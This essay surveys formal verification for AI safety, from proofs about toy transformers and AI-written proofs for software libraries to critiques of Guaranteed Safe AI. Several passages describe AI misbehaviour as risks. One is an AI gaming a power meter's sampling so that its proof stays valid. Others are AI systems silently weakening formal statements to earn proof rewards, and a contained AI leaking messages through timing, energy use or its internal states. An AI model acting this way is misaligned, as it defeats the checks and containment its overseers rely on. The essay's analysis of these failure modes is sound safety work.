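In 2024 Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tried a different approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. Mechanistic interpretability means trying to work out what computation a network's weights perform. Someone who understands how a network works should be able to prove things about it without checking every case, just as the induction proof about the array program covers arrays of any length.

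Gross and colleagues trained tiny one-layer transformers to read four numbers between 0 and 63 and report the largest. They then proved lower bounds on accuracy, the share of all possible inputs that a network answers correctly. They tested about a hundred proof strategies on 151 networks trained from different random starting weights.

The simplest strategy is to run the network on all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs and count the right answers. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of how the network works. The shorter proofs use the fact that these networks attend most to the largest number and copy it to the output. They can make an error only if the other numbers receive too much attention. A proof can therefore group the inputs by three of their numbers and check the worst case in each group. Still shorter proofs use only pairs of numbers, replace some of the weights with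 a simpler description, and allow for whatever it leaves out.

The table shows roughly how the number of cases grows with the vocabulary, the set of symbols the network can read. Language models have vocabularies of around 100,000 tokens.

| Proof | Cases for a vocabulary of *v* | *v* = 64 | *v* = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input of four tokens | *v*⁴ | 16.8 million | 10²⁰ |
| Group by three tokens | *v*³ | 262,144 | 10¹⁵ |
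| Group by two tokens | *v*² | 4,096 | 10¹⁰ |

These figures are for a one-layer network and an input of four tokens. Trying every possible input of 1,000 tokens would mean checking 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ cases, and each case takes more computation in a larger network.

The shorter proofs also guaranteed less. Trained weights contain many small irregularities where researchers can find no structure. In practice these mostly cancel out, but a proof has to allow for the worst combination, and the allowances compound from one part of the network to the next. Gross and colleagues identify this as a key obstacle. If the allowance doubled at each layer, it would grow by a factor of about a million billion over 50 layers. The resulting bound would be true but useless, such as a guarantee that the network is right at least 0% of the time.

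Quinn Dougherty, who promotes formal methods for AI security, considers the paper close to a negative result and thinks it was the last chance to verify neural networks in time to matter. Even for a toy problem, the compute needed for its most efficient proofs grew only a little more slowly than the cube of the model's size, and proofs about real models would need far too much.

The paper did find that a better understanding of a network led to tighter bounds, so interpretability research could reduce the computation such proofs need. Wilson Wu, Louis Jaburi, Jacob Drori and Gross later applied the method to networks that had learned to combine the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects. Their proof ran about three times faster than checking all 14,400 combinations, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. But these networks had one hidden layer, and checking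 every combination was already easy, so the result doesn't resolve Dougherty's objection about the computation needed for large transformers.

### Checking the output instead

Hatfield-Dodds similarly calls model weights "completely intractable to reason about", because even a very small language model is far larger than anything verification tools can usefully handle.

Supporters of GS AI reply that a checker can examine the system's output instead of its weights, as it did with the plans for the town's battery.

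The reply works when the AI produces something we can prove claims about, such as a plan, a program or a chip design. But a valid proof shows only that one output is acceptable, not that the AI is trustworthy. Hatfield-Dodds's objection is therefore strong against certifying a model but much weaker against certifying its outputs.

Computer code is probably the most promising kind of output to verify, since it already has an exact meaning. For most of the history of formal verification, though, proofs about code took so much work that hardly anyone could use them.

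### Twenty person-years for one kernel

*Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) lists CompCert among the first major successes in large-scale software verification. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates code in the language C into instructions for a processor. A proof dating from 2005, in the proof assistant Rocq, shows that the translation preserves what the original program does.

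The best-known example of software proved correct is seL4, a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which parts of memory each program can use. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a proof that its 8,700 lines of C do what their specification requires. The proof ran to about 200,000 lines and took about 20 person-years, including the development of tools and methods, compared with a little over two person-years to write the kernel.

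The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) then tested whether this kind of software could withstand attackers. In its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems programme (HACMS), which began in 2012, engineers rebuilt the software of a small quadcopter and of Boeing's unmanned Little Bird helicopter around verified components, including seL4. Professional hackers had six weeks and the source code but could not take over the quadcopter. On the helicopter, they started with control of one onboard computer system and still could not reach the flight controls.

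HACMS showed that verification can stop skilled attackers, at least when it covers the components they need to get through. But verifying 8,700 lines of code took 20 person-years. At that rate, a million lines of ordinary software would take more than two thousand person-years.

### Claude and the 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported a project with Theorem, a company that builds AI for program verification, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Gross and Agrawal, whose proofs about toy transformers had come to require so many resources, were among those who worked on it.

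The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing, which means running software on many automatically generated inputs. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small program that passes the input to part of the library. A crash means there is a bug, but a test without crashes doesn't prove there are none, because there are about 10²⁴¹ possible inputs of just 100 bytes and a fuzzer can only try a tiny fraction of them.

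Anthropic and Theorem turned these tests into statements about every input up to a certain size. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the property, which for a program *P* amounts to this:

for every input smaller than 64 MB, *P* exits normally in the modelled machine, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion

An assertion is a condition that a programmer writes into the code and expects always to be true. A memory-safety error occurs when a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't, as in the array program.

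Because the fuzz tests already existed, people did not have to define a correct run for each library. Theorem had used a similar advantage earlier in the year, when AI translated a textbook's formal statements from Rocq to Lean without anyone having to define correctness case by case (*lf-lean*, 2026). Theorem puts the human effort for all 1,276 statements at about two person-days, against an estimated 2.75 person-years by hand, a speed-up of about 350 times. However, a textbook is tidier than most working software.

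Claude wrote the proofs for the libraries, and Rocq's kernel checked them. The kernel is the small part of the proof assistant that decides whether a proof is valid. This division of work puts the GS AI reply into practice, because nobody had to verify Claude's weights.

### A model of the machine

A proof about compiled code needs a mathematical description of the machine that runs the code. Anthropic and Theorem used RISC-V, a processor design with a relatively simple set of instructions. According to EconoTimes, they modelled each program as a single-threaded static binary, which does one thing at a time and contains all the library code it needs. The model also included the behaviour of Linux and a fixed amount of memory.

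Verifying compiled code removes the need to trust the compiler, which may introduce errors. A proof about a higher level of the software can miss a fault in a lower one. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a widely used compression library, exposed a buffer overflow (a write past the end of an array) in the Lean runtime. The proof did not cover the runtime, which is the software that supports Lean programs while they run.

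Other recent work has stayed with the source code and involved people more closely. *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST* (Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI agents built proofs about parts of another compression library. One component, lzma_decode, took 1,595 agent sessions. People approved the specifications and Rocq checked the results. The proofs establish that, if certain conditions hold when the code starts, it is memory-safe and produces the right result if it finishes. The work exposed a flaw in how the decoder handled an empty input.

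### The size and price of the proofs

*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) reports that Claude's proofs about the 123 libraries came to 180 million lines. OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, gives about 600,000 lines of proof for a program of 18,000 instructions, or 33 lines per instruction. If each of the 239 entry points is a separate program of that size, the total would be about 143 million, reasonably close to 180 million. The programmer Alperen Keles mentions a billion lines, which is hard to reconcile with the other figures unless it includes drafts.

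The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes. Assuming ten tokens per line, 180 million lines of proof contain 1.8 billion tokens. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Mythos 5.2, so generating them once would cost roughly $72,000. Claude must also have read a great deal of code and made many failed attempts. If that raised the cost tenfold, the project would have cost $720,000, or about $3,000 per entry point. Twenty person-years of expert work would cost several million dollars.

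But this comparison makes the newer project look better than it should, because Klein and colleagues proved much more about seL4. Their proof shows that the kernel does what its specification requires, whereas Claude's proofs mostly show that programs don't crash. An image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file would still meet that standard. The 20 person-years spent on seL4 also included inventing methods that later projects could use.

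Two other parts of the project proved more than the absence of crashes. OpenNET reports that Claude proved that the Linux kernel's implementation of zlib follows RFC 1950, which defines the format. Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of Python, with a proof that it matches the semantics of CPython, the standard interpreter. The team then ran more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs on both interpreters. The results agreed in 99.95% of cases, and all the differences came from known edge cases. The team needed these tests because the proof compares the new interpreter with a written account of how CPython behaves, which could be wrong.

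### Hundreds of bugs

An attempt to prove that a program never crashes can get stuck at a step that is false for some input, as happened with the eight-bit counter, and that input may reveal a bug. OpenNET reports that Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed. The bugs included logical errors and security vulnerabilities, among them a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. Anthropic says that some of the bugs had gone undetected for years.

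These discoveries may be the most immediately useful result, because fixing a bug helps people who use the library on any computer, while the proof applies only to the compiled program and the modeled machine.

That program differs from the versions most people use. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) points out that the proofs concern RISC-V programs built with musl, a small version of the standard C library. Anthropic acknowledges that most people run the libraries on x86 or ARM processors and dynamically link glibc, a larger version, which means their programs load the shared code at startup instead of carrying their own copy. OpenNET lists problems with multiple threads, dynamic linking and hardware faults among the risks that the proofs leave open.

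The proofs also cover only the parts of a library that a fuzz test can reach through one of the 239 entry points, which may leave out some functions. EconoTimes notes that the guarantee does not rule out other bugs. Claude found no proof for some programs. Anthropic is publishing the specifications for these programs, the proofs for programs that needed no changes, and the components that people have to trust. It has invited others to check them.

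### Who checks the statements

When proofs are easier to produce, some of the work shifts to checking what they establish. Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that a person can easily check a bug report but not a claim that software is verified. Software checks the proof, but people still have to decide whether the proved statement means what it appears to mean, whether the model of the machine is accurate and whether the proof checker is sound. A mistake in any of these judgements could make a valid proof worthless. For the binary proofs, the machine model includes the processor's instructions and the behaviour of Linux, which Keles still considers a very large amount to trust.

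Researchers used to stake their reputations on a few verified systems, and many experts examined each one, but CompCert and seL4 still had bugs. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified software" perhaps a thousandfold, far too much for experts to examine as closely. He wants people to name the properties they have proved instead of using that phrase. By that standard, Claude has proved a no-crash property for 239 programs that use the 123 libraries, but nobody has "verified" the libraries themselves.

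Keles is right about the wording, but there is less to check than it may seem. Leip notes that the proof checker and the machine model are one-time work that many proofs can share. The statements about individual programs are much shorter than their proofs, and in Anthropic and Theorem's project they follow a common pattern. A hundred people reviewing one model of RISC-V would improve confidence in all 239 results. But an error in the model would also affect all 239, making it a common cause in the sense used earlier for layers.

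### A program on an ordinary processor

A week after Anthropic's announcement, the security company Zellic and its partner V12 published a proof about a program for x86, the type of processor in many personal computers and servers. Leip believes it is the first published machine-checked proof to cover the whole run of a Linux process with a static x86 program built on glibc. The project began only in mid-September and used AI models guided by human experts.

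The same kind of program is much more complicated on x86. Before a simple C program reaches its own code, glibc typically executes about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl does on RISC-V. It also selects different versions of some functions to suit the processor. Leip's example is a function that compares two pieces of text. In musl on RISC-V, it has 14 instructions, four of which are branches. The version that glibc selected on Zellic's test machine has 316 instructions, including 45 jumps, and uses instructions that process many bytes at once.

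Zellic's model, written in Lean, covers the program's start-up, memory use, reading and writing of data, and exit. The theorem is that every run that reaches the program's main function ends in a specified way. It allows a run to get stuck or crash during start-up, though it limits what the process can do in the meantime. Keles wants people to look for this sort of detail. Someone who heard only that Zellic had verified the program from start to finish might assume that it always runs.

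The proof also assumes that the processor matches the one in Zellic's test machine, that Linux grants the program's requests for memory, and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. The program must be single-threaded and statically linked, as in Anthropic and Theorem's project. Even so, the proof uses a machine model much closer to the computers that people use. However, it covers only one small program, and Zellic has yet to show that its method works at the scale of 123 libraries.

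### Why the networks have not followed

AI has made proofs much easier to find, but that helps only if a reasonably short proof exists. Leip observes that proofs about software get longer as the code gets larger and more complex. At 33 lines of proof per instruction, a program ten times as long might need ten times as much proof, which an AI system can write. Software engineers also divide programs into functions that each do a limited job, so a proof can deal with one function at a time and reuse the result wherever the program calls that function.

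Training doesn't divide a network in this way. The proofs that Gross and colleagues found for their toy transformers either went through a rapidly growing number of cases or gave much weaker bounds. Writing proofs faster wouldn't make it possible to get through 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ cases. The fuzz tests also supplied a clear property to prove about each library, but nobody has an equivalent set of statements about what a large language model should do.

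Short proofs about large networks may still be possible. AI systems proved several famous conjectures in 2026, and they might also find structure in a network's weights where human researchers see only noise, which could make the proofs short enough to check. That would be a discovery about how networks work, and the successful proofs about ordinary software give little reason to expect it soon.

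Tegmark and Omohundro propose replacing networks with verified code, which would avoid the problem. Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but doubts that explicit code can match machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. For those tasks, people would still use networks and would need another way to deal with their risks.

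## The gap between a proof and the world

Claude's proofs about the 123 libraries rest on a model of a processor, and engineers design processors to follow exact rules, but nobody designed the bodies, minds and societies that a dangerous AI system could harm. In a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argued that proofs are therefore unlikely to protect us from the most serious AI threats in the near term. Ammann calls the essay one of the two most substantive critiques she knew of when she wrote *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*.

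Dickson's argument has three main premises:

1. Mathematical proofs apply to systems of symbols, not to the physical world.
2. The AI threats of greatest concern are too complex to model precisely.
3. Nobody can collect the data about starting conditions that a precise model would need.

He concludes that we can at best get guarantees about rough approximations of the world over short periods. He still values formal verification for finding bugs, including in AI systems that may one day run power plants. He also thinks AI's help with the modelling will come too late, though this objection concerns timing rather than what a proof can establish.

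### Verified software on an unverified spacecraft

Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a verification tool called PropCheck to show that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail. They proved nothing about the landing, and a short circuit could still have ended the mission.

About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis that Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. By that estimate, perfect software would have lowered the failure rate only from about 50% to about 40%.

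The example shows how little a proof about software covers. It is weaker evidence against GS AI, whose world model would also include the parachute and the Martian atmosphere. Dickson replies that nobody has such a guarantee for any engineered system in the physical world, although one would be worth a lot of money. Companies have spent heavily on self-driving cars and still can't prove that a car won't crash.

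Ammann accepts that every GS AI guarantee is about a model and that no model is perfect, but she argues that a model can be true without being exact. For example, a model might predict that a temperature will stay below 50 without predicting its value, which is enough if the equipment is safe at any temperature below 50. She also points to a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained entirely in simulation. Its designers couldn't easily model the soft rubber of the bat, so they approximated it with three extra springs, which was accurate enough for the robot to beat most human players.

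The robot is a poor example of a sound overapproximation, as Ammann partly concedes, because nobody has proved a limit on the error that the springs introduce. The temperature example is better, but to know that the temperature stays below 50, someone has to have identified everything that could heat the equipment. A generous margin covers uncertainty about the known causes but doesn't protect against a cause that the model leaves out.

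The model of the town's power line has the same weakness. It allows for any amount of sunshine, but if a neighbouring town starts drawing electricity through the same line, the equation for the flow is wrong, and no margin for sunshine will correct it.

Omohundro thinks physics limits how much a model can leave out. Replying to Dickson, he cited the physicist Sean Carroll's argument that known physics completely describes everything in ordinary human experience. Another commenter objected that engineers can't calculate from the laws of physics. They use separate approximations for optical fibres, friction and fluids, take much of the detail from measurements, and overbuild their systems to suppress effects they can't model. The commenter argued that someone who knew only quantum field theory could not predict how water freezes under high pressure.

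The known laws of physics make it unlikely that a new force will disrupt a power grid, but they don't supply a model that anyone can compute with. In most fields, confidence that a model leaves out nothing important will have to come from experience and measurement, as it does in ordinary engineering.

Ammann would add a runtime monitor to catch the model's mistakes. The guarantee holds only while the model is right, and the monitor checks whether it still is. In a comment on her post, Hatfield-Dodds calls monitoring an excellent idea but goes too far in saying it would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". Still, a monitor can detect only errors that show up in its measurements, and it helps only if there is still time to act. For example, a backup controller can disconnect a factory within seconds, but there is no comparable way to recall a virus.

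Ammann's more general defence is that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, and GS AI at least makes them explicit. Hatfield-Dodds answers that someone still has to show that the world model matches reality. He would rather spend the time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and asking why it would or wouldn't.

A list of threats also makes assumptions explicit, so GS AI has no special advantage there. But proving a result also checks that the written assumptions are enough to support it. If the town's engineers forgot to set an upper limit on demand, they would be unable to complete a proof and would notice the omission. They would get no such warning about the neighbouring town, because the equation already assumes that nobody else uses the line.

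### Minds and missing data

Precise models need precise data, which is difficult to collect. Dickson gives the example of a 2024 project in which Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain. The work took years and produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At that rate, a map of a whole brain would take 1.4 million petabytes and would show only the brain's structure.

Ammann replies that full data about starting conditions is needed only for precise predictions. The model of the town's demand covers thousands of households without data on what any of them is doing. This is a good answer to the objection about data for power lines, water tanks and other systems whose limits engineers can measure.

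Modeling works less well for individual people. Suppose a verifier has to show that a chatbot's answer will not mislead anyone. As Dickson points out, the user may post the answer online, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so the model's designers don't know whose mind to represent. A model that allowed for every possible reaction would be sound, but no answer would pass.

In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds dismissed as "risible" the claim that sound overapproximations can be anything other than empty. He was writing about overapproximations in general, but another commenter, who had spent part of a PhD on program synthesis, asked how anyone would build one of human psychology. Ammann had proposed GS AI partly for systems that might be able to manipulate the people who talk to them.

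A third commenter sketched an answer that assumes no message shorter than *N* bits can manipulate a person. The AI would communicate at most one bit each time it is used, and people would stop using it after *N* times. If the AI answered once an hour, it would reach a limit of 1,000 bits in about six weeks. But nobody knows a safe value for *N*, and 1,000 bits in a minute might be more dangerous than 1,000 bits in a year. An ordinary page of text contains a few thousand bits, so a 1,000-bit limit would also rule out conversation.

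The sketch shows that a useful bound on psychological influence is conceivable, but it restricts the AI to little more than confirming or withholding an answer. That restriction might suit a battery controller, but Dickson's premise about complexity still holds for systems meant to talk to people, and Ammann herself considers GS AI unpromising for chatbots.

### DNA synthesis as a test

Both sides use the DNA synthesis machine as an example, but they disagree about what someone would have to prove.

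Dickson assumes that predicting a new virus's effects precisely requires simulating the virus and a whole human body over several years. The most advanced simulation he found, from the University of Illinois in 2022, covered 20 minutes in the life of one minimal cell with two billion atoms. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a year contains about 26,000 periods of 20 minutes. Simulating a body for one year would therefore take roughly a billion billion times as much computation, even if human cells were no more complicated than the minimal cell and did not interact.

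Tegmark and Omohundro wrote about machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and did not propose simulating what a sequence does in the body. But Dalrymple and colleagues proposed bounding the risk that a sequence has harmful uses, which requires some account of what it might do there.

Ammann argues that her check for cell entry, a much smaller calculation, is enough. A verifier would pair every protein the virus codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, and model whether each pair could let the virus in. Each model would cover only a patch of cell membrane 100 nanometres in radius.

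Suppose the virus codes for ten proteins and human cells carry 3,000 kinds of surface protein. The resulting 30,000 pairs are few enough to examine, but the check has to be extremely accurate. If it wrongly flags one harmless pair in a thousand, and the errors are independent, it will raise about 30 false alarms for every harmless virus and approve almost none. To approve even half of them, it could wrongly flag only about one pair in 43,000, and it would still have to catch every pair that allows entry. Current methods for predicting how proteins bind give estimates, not proofs.

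The check could also miss a danger because of how it defines entry. Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the cell surface, so a model that included only proteins would not be sound. A virus that can't enter human cells today might mutate until it can. Other harms don't involve a virus entering human cells. Bacteria can release toxins, a virus can kill livestock or crops, and Dickson mentions DNA that someone inserts directly into human cells with gene-editing tools.

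The check would also forbid useful products, because many gene therapies and some vaccines use modified viruses to carry genes into human cells. Ammann suggests allowing a sequence that could help a virus enter cells if researchers have found an antibody that neutralises it. Hospitals would need to make these antibodies quickly, and a monitoring network would watch for the sequences in the environment. She acknowledges that this is beyond current capabilities. Her proposal would also change what the guarantee means, since the machine could then make dangerous sequences and people would rely on a fast medical response.

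Omohundro's alternative, a list of sequences approved by a biosafety board, avoids the biology altogether.

| Approach | What the model has to cover | Harm it could miss | Useful products it would block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulate the whole body | Every cell in a person, for years | Harm to people unlike the one simulated, or to animals and crops | Few, if it worked |
| Check for cell entry | Viral proteins and the surface of human cells | Toxins, bacteria, later mutations, harm to animals and crops | Viral gene therapies and some vaccines |
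| Allow only listed sequences | The synthesis machine | Anything the board approves by mistake | Every new sequence until the board approves it |

The list is the only one of the three that engineers could plausibly build soon. Dickson says we should not expect provably safe synthesis machines. He is right if "safe" means that the machine can detect whether any sequence it receives is harmful, because nobody can prove an arbitrary sequence harmless. His argument is much weaker against a proof that the machine makes only listed sequences.

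### Writing down what counts as harm

Even with a perfect model of the world, people would still have to decide what to forbid, and even a narrow term can be hard to define. Hatfield-Dodds offered a bet that nobody would produce a formally verified lock that resists picking. Another reader suggested that the parties first define "picking". The definition would presumably exclude a robot arm that takes the key from Hatfield-Dodds's pocket, but it is unclear whether it would include a custom device that defeats the lock by a mechanical trick no locksmith has thought of.

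Harm is much harder to define. A genuine photograph shown out of context can mislead people, as Dickson notes, so a rule against false content would miss it. The same piece of DNA can be part of a vaccine or a weapon. People therefore specify a proxy instead, a measurable condition that usually goes along with what they want.

A proxy can work well until an AI system searches hard for the best way to satisfy it. Suppose the town's specification limits the flow recorded by a meter that takes a reading every five minutes. Demand is 95 MW and there is no sun. To store cheap electricity, an AI could charge the battery at 20 MW between readings and stop just before each one. The line would carry 115 MW most of the time, but the meter would never record more than 95 MW, so the proof that the plan meets the specification would be valid.

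Few plans chosen at random would exploit the meter like this. Say that one in a million acceptable plans is harmful in a way the specification overlooks. A search through *N* acceptable plans includes at least one of these with probability

1 − (1 − 0.000001)*ᴺ*

For 1,000 plans this is 0.1%, but for ten million it is 99.995%. If the harmful plan is also the cheapest, as it often will be because ignoring something the specification leaves out tends to save money, the AI will choose it. Capping the safety specification's score, as Dalrymple and colleagues recommend, doesn't prevent this, because the AI is trying to lower the cost rather than raise the safety score.

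Ammann has several answers. A specification can be deliberately cautious, forbidding whole regions of states in one setting rather than trying to express everything people value. Specialised AI tools can generate strange plans that meet the specification, so that engineers can find and close the gaps. And because the specification is public and exact, outsiders can criticise it. By contrast, it is unclear how the wording of a language model's constitution affects the model's behaviour.

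These measures would probably catch the trick with the meter, since an engineer who saw the plan would recognise the problem at once. They help less with harms that nobody recognises. Ammann quotes the computer scientist Tom Dietterich's objection that safety in an open world can't be proved, because a proof would need a perfect account of everything we are uncertain about. She replies that GS AI works within particular settings, which concedes much of his point.

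A system can also be incorrect even when every part has a correct specification. Hatfield-Dodds points out in *All of Zac Hatfield-Dodds's Comments + Replies* that many bugs come from feature interactions, a term coined by the computer scientist Pamela Zave. For example, a phone company might let customers block calls from a particular number and also forward calls. If forwarding replaces the caller's number with the forwarder's, a blocked caller can get through even though both features work as specified.

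Harm to other systems is especially hard to specify, even when everything involved is software. A programmer can prove that a program has no buffer overflows by examining that program, but, as one of Dickson's commenters explained, this isn't enough to prove that it will never damage anything else. An old database server somewhere on the internet may have an unknown bug that a series of ordinary requests would trigger. To rule out such damage, the specification would have to describe every server the program might contact, including bugs nobody has found.

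Omohundro would verify the server instead, so that no series of requests could break it. That is the better strategy where people can rebuild what needs protecting, as they can with a database server but not with the human immune system.

### Cheap proofs of the wrong statement

When a proof took years, experts spent much of that time working out what to prove. With AI, proofs take much less work, but deciding what to prove is no easier. In *The proof is in the spec*, an article for the verification company Runtime Verification, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue that the bottleneck has moved to specifications, models and assumptions. Their example is a queue that several parts of a program use at once. Before anyone can prove it correct, someone has to decide whether "correct" means that it never corrupts memory, never gets stuck or always returns items in order, and whether to assume that the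 computer can run out of memory.

An AI system that writes the model, the specification and the proof can make all three agree even when none of them matches the program. Researchers asked Claude to formally model how etcd, a widely used database, keeps its copies consistent using a method called Raft. Claude returned essentially the model in the appendix of the original Raft paper. It passed every automatic check but had little to do with etcd's code. Across leading AI models, such specifications scored close to 100% for correct syntax and about 46% for matching the real program.

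A specification can also make a false claim provable. In one test, researchers gave an AI system the incorrect statement that if 3*ˣ* = 5, then 3*ˣ*⁺² = 51. The right answer is 45, because 3*ˣ*⁺² = 9 × 3*ˣ*. The system translated the statement into Lean but added the condition that *x* is a natural number. No natural number satisfies 3*ˣ* = 5, and in logic anything follows from an impossible assumption. A proof assistant would therefore accept a valid proof of the false claim. Every specialised translation system in the test made silent changes like this, and those best at translating true statements did it most.

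In another study that Tolmach and Klaus cite, an AI agent translated graduate-level mathematics into Lean. Of its translations, 89.5% compiled, but only 60.5% were faithful to the original. Having a second AI system check the specifications helps only partly. In a study of software specifications, AI judges missed a quarter of the faulty ones.

An AI system that is rewarded whenever a proof succeeds can earn the reward by weakening the statement being proved instead of fixing the program. Engineers can reduce this risk by checking that the proof's assumptions don't contradict each other, by comparing the outputs of the formal model and the real program on the same random inputs, and by translating the code with fixed rules instead of a language model. The rules can also be wrong, but correcting one corrects every translation that uses it.

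Keles expects the difficulty to grow as software gets closer to its users. A database is like a car's engine, whose job engineers can describe mathematically, while a user interface is more like the seat, for which there are guidelines and preferences but no formula. By that comparison, "don't harm people" is among the hardest requirements to describe mathematically.

### Programs that no method can decide

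Some people object to verification on mathematical grounds. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no method can decide, for every program, whether it eventually stops. If a program *H* could do this, a programmer could write a program *D* that runs *H* on *D*'s own text and does the opposite of what *H* predicts, running forever if the prediction is that *D* will stop and stopping otherwise. *H* would then be wrong about *D*, so no such *H* exists. Henry Rice later extended the result to every question about what programs compute, except those with the same answer for all programs.

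Omohundro replies that nobody needs to verify every possible program, because engineers can design theirs so that proofs are possible. In the array program, the counter goes up by one on each pass and stops at *n*, so the loop clearly ends. But a program that tries larger and larger numbers until it finds an exception to a mathematical conjecture stops only if the conjecture is false. Engineers who need a guarantee can avoid writing loops of that kind.

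A verifier can also reject any program that lacks a valid proof, as the Airlock does with actions. Undecidability is therefore a weak objection to a system that requires the AI to supply a proof, though it would be a strong objection to a promise to verify whatever software people already use.

One drawback of Omohundro's reply is that most existing software was not written with proofs in mind. He expects a dangerous transition in which attackers can exploit these older systems. His reply also does not extend to biology, where the systems that need protecting already exist and nobody can redesign them to make proofs easier.

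### Effects outside the model

A designed system can still have effects that its formal model leaves out. One example is a side channel, a physical effect such as timing or heat through which a verified system can leak information or fail.

For example, a program might compare a password with the correct one letter by letter and stop at the first difference. An engineer can prove that it accepts only the correct password. But the program takes slightly longer when the first letter is right, and longer still when the first two are. An attacker who can measure these delays can work out the letters one at a time. For a password of eight lower-case letters, that takes at most 8 × 26 = 208 attempts, instead of up to 26⁸, or about 209 billion.

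The engineer can add time to the model and prove that every comparison takes equally long. An attacker might then measure the processor's power use or the radio waves it gives off. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks on processors that guess which instructions come next and run them early. When the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results but leaves traces that an attacker can detect through timing. A model that includes only the official results of each instruction would miss these traces.

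In a comment on Ammann's post, Omohundro proposes specifying the attacker as well as the system. If attackers can reach a device only through its intended digital connections, a proof about the software is enough. If they can also touch the device or put sensors near it, engineers need a physical model and a proof against that wider class of attackers, which he says goes beyond today's common practice. Such a proof can rule out attacks through every channel in the model, but it can't show that the model includes every channel that exists in the world.

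Side channels can also let a contained AI communicate more than its one-bit limit allows. If the AI can choose which second of a minute to answer in, the timing can carry almost six more bits. Engineers could release every answer at a fixed time, but variations in the AI's energy use might also carry information. A safety measure can open a channel too. One commenter imagines an AI that arranges its internal states to spell out a message, which a researcher reads while studying how the system works.

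### Whether this is the machine in the proof

Suppose someone has proved that a synthesis machine of a particular design can make only approved sequences. Dickson asks how owners can know that their machine has that design. A factory defect or a hidden circuit would make the proof irrelevant, and a thorough inspection might mean taking the machine apart. Dickson thinks such guarantees would need continuous physical inspection, which could expose secrets and create security risks. For a chatbot on the internet, he sees no way for users to know that a proof applies to the system answering them.

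Ammann proposes cryptographic authentication, in which a chip would use a secret key to sign a statement identifying the program it is running. Anyone could then check the signature remotely and compare the program with the one in the proof. A company could also use zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a statement is true without revealing why, to demonstrate some properties of its system without publishing the code.

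This answers Dickson's point about distant systems better than his point about hardware. A valid signature shows that someone with the key signed the statement, but not that the factory built the chip correctly or that nobody has extracted the key. Ammann agrees that the hardware also has to be trustworthy and points to work on detecting tampering. Users would no longer have to inspect every machine themselves, but they would have to trust the factory, the protection of the key and the mathematics of the signature.

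### A guarantee that depends on a hard problem

The mathematics of signatures rests on its own unproved assumption. A typical security proof in cryptography shows that anyone who could break a system could also solve a certain mathematical problem. If the problem is too hard for any attacker's computer, the system is secure. Cryptographers usually assume it is, because many experts have tried and failed to find a fast solution.

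In 1979 the computer scientist Michael Rabin published a system for signatures and encryption. He proved that anyone who could undo its scrambling without the secret key could also factor large numbers, which means finding the prime numbers that multiply to give them.

In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a large enough quantum computer could factor large numbers quickly. The number of steps in his algorithm grows roughly with the cube of the number of digits, so doubling the digits multiplies the steps by only about eight.

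Rabin's proof is still valid, but it offers no protection against an attacker whose computer can factor large numbers easily. The assumption that factoring is hard is at least short and public, and many people have tried to refute it. A world model for a synthesis machine or a power grid would contain many more assumptions, and far fewer people would be checking most of them for mistakes.

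## Bounds on the probability of harm

A guarantee based on a single world model can fail if that model leaves something out, and testing provides little information about very rare events. By the 3/*N* rule, showing that a system fails less than once in a billion trials takes about three billion trials without a failure. Some researchers are therefore trying to estimate or bound the probability of harm by reasoning about the world or about the inside of a neural network.

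### Keeping many theories of the world

In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose a guardrail that considers many theories of the world at once. They compare it to a committee of wise people who each have a different theory, one of which is right, though nobody knows which. A majority vote will go wrong if the member with the correct theory is in the minority. A safer rule is to exclude members whose theories fit the evidence too badly, then listen to whichever remaining member predicts the most harm.

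The method starts by giving each theory a prior weight, its probability before any evidence. Bayes' rule then updates the weights:

new weight ∝ prior weight × probability of the evidence under that theory

The guardrail ranks the theories by their new weights and keeps the plausible ones. A theory is plausible if its weight is at least a fraction *α* of the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it. The cautious estimate is the highest probability of harm under any plausible theory, and the guardrail rejects an action if this estimate exceeds a chosen limit.

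The main result concerns how often the cautious estimate can be too low. Let *w* be the prior weight of the true theory, and let *δ* be the chance of failure that the designers accept. If *α* is less than *δw*, then with probability at least 1 − *δ*,

true probability of harm ≤ cautious estimate

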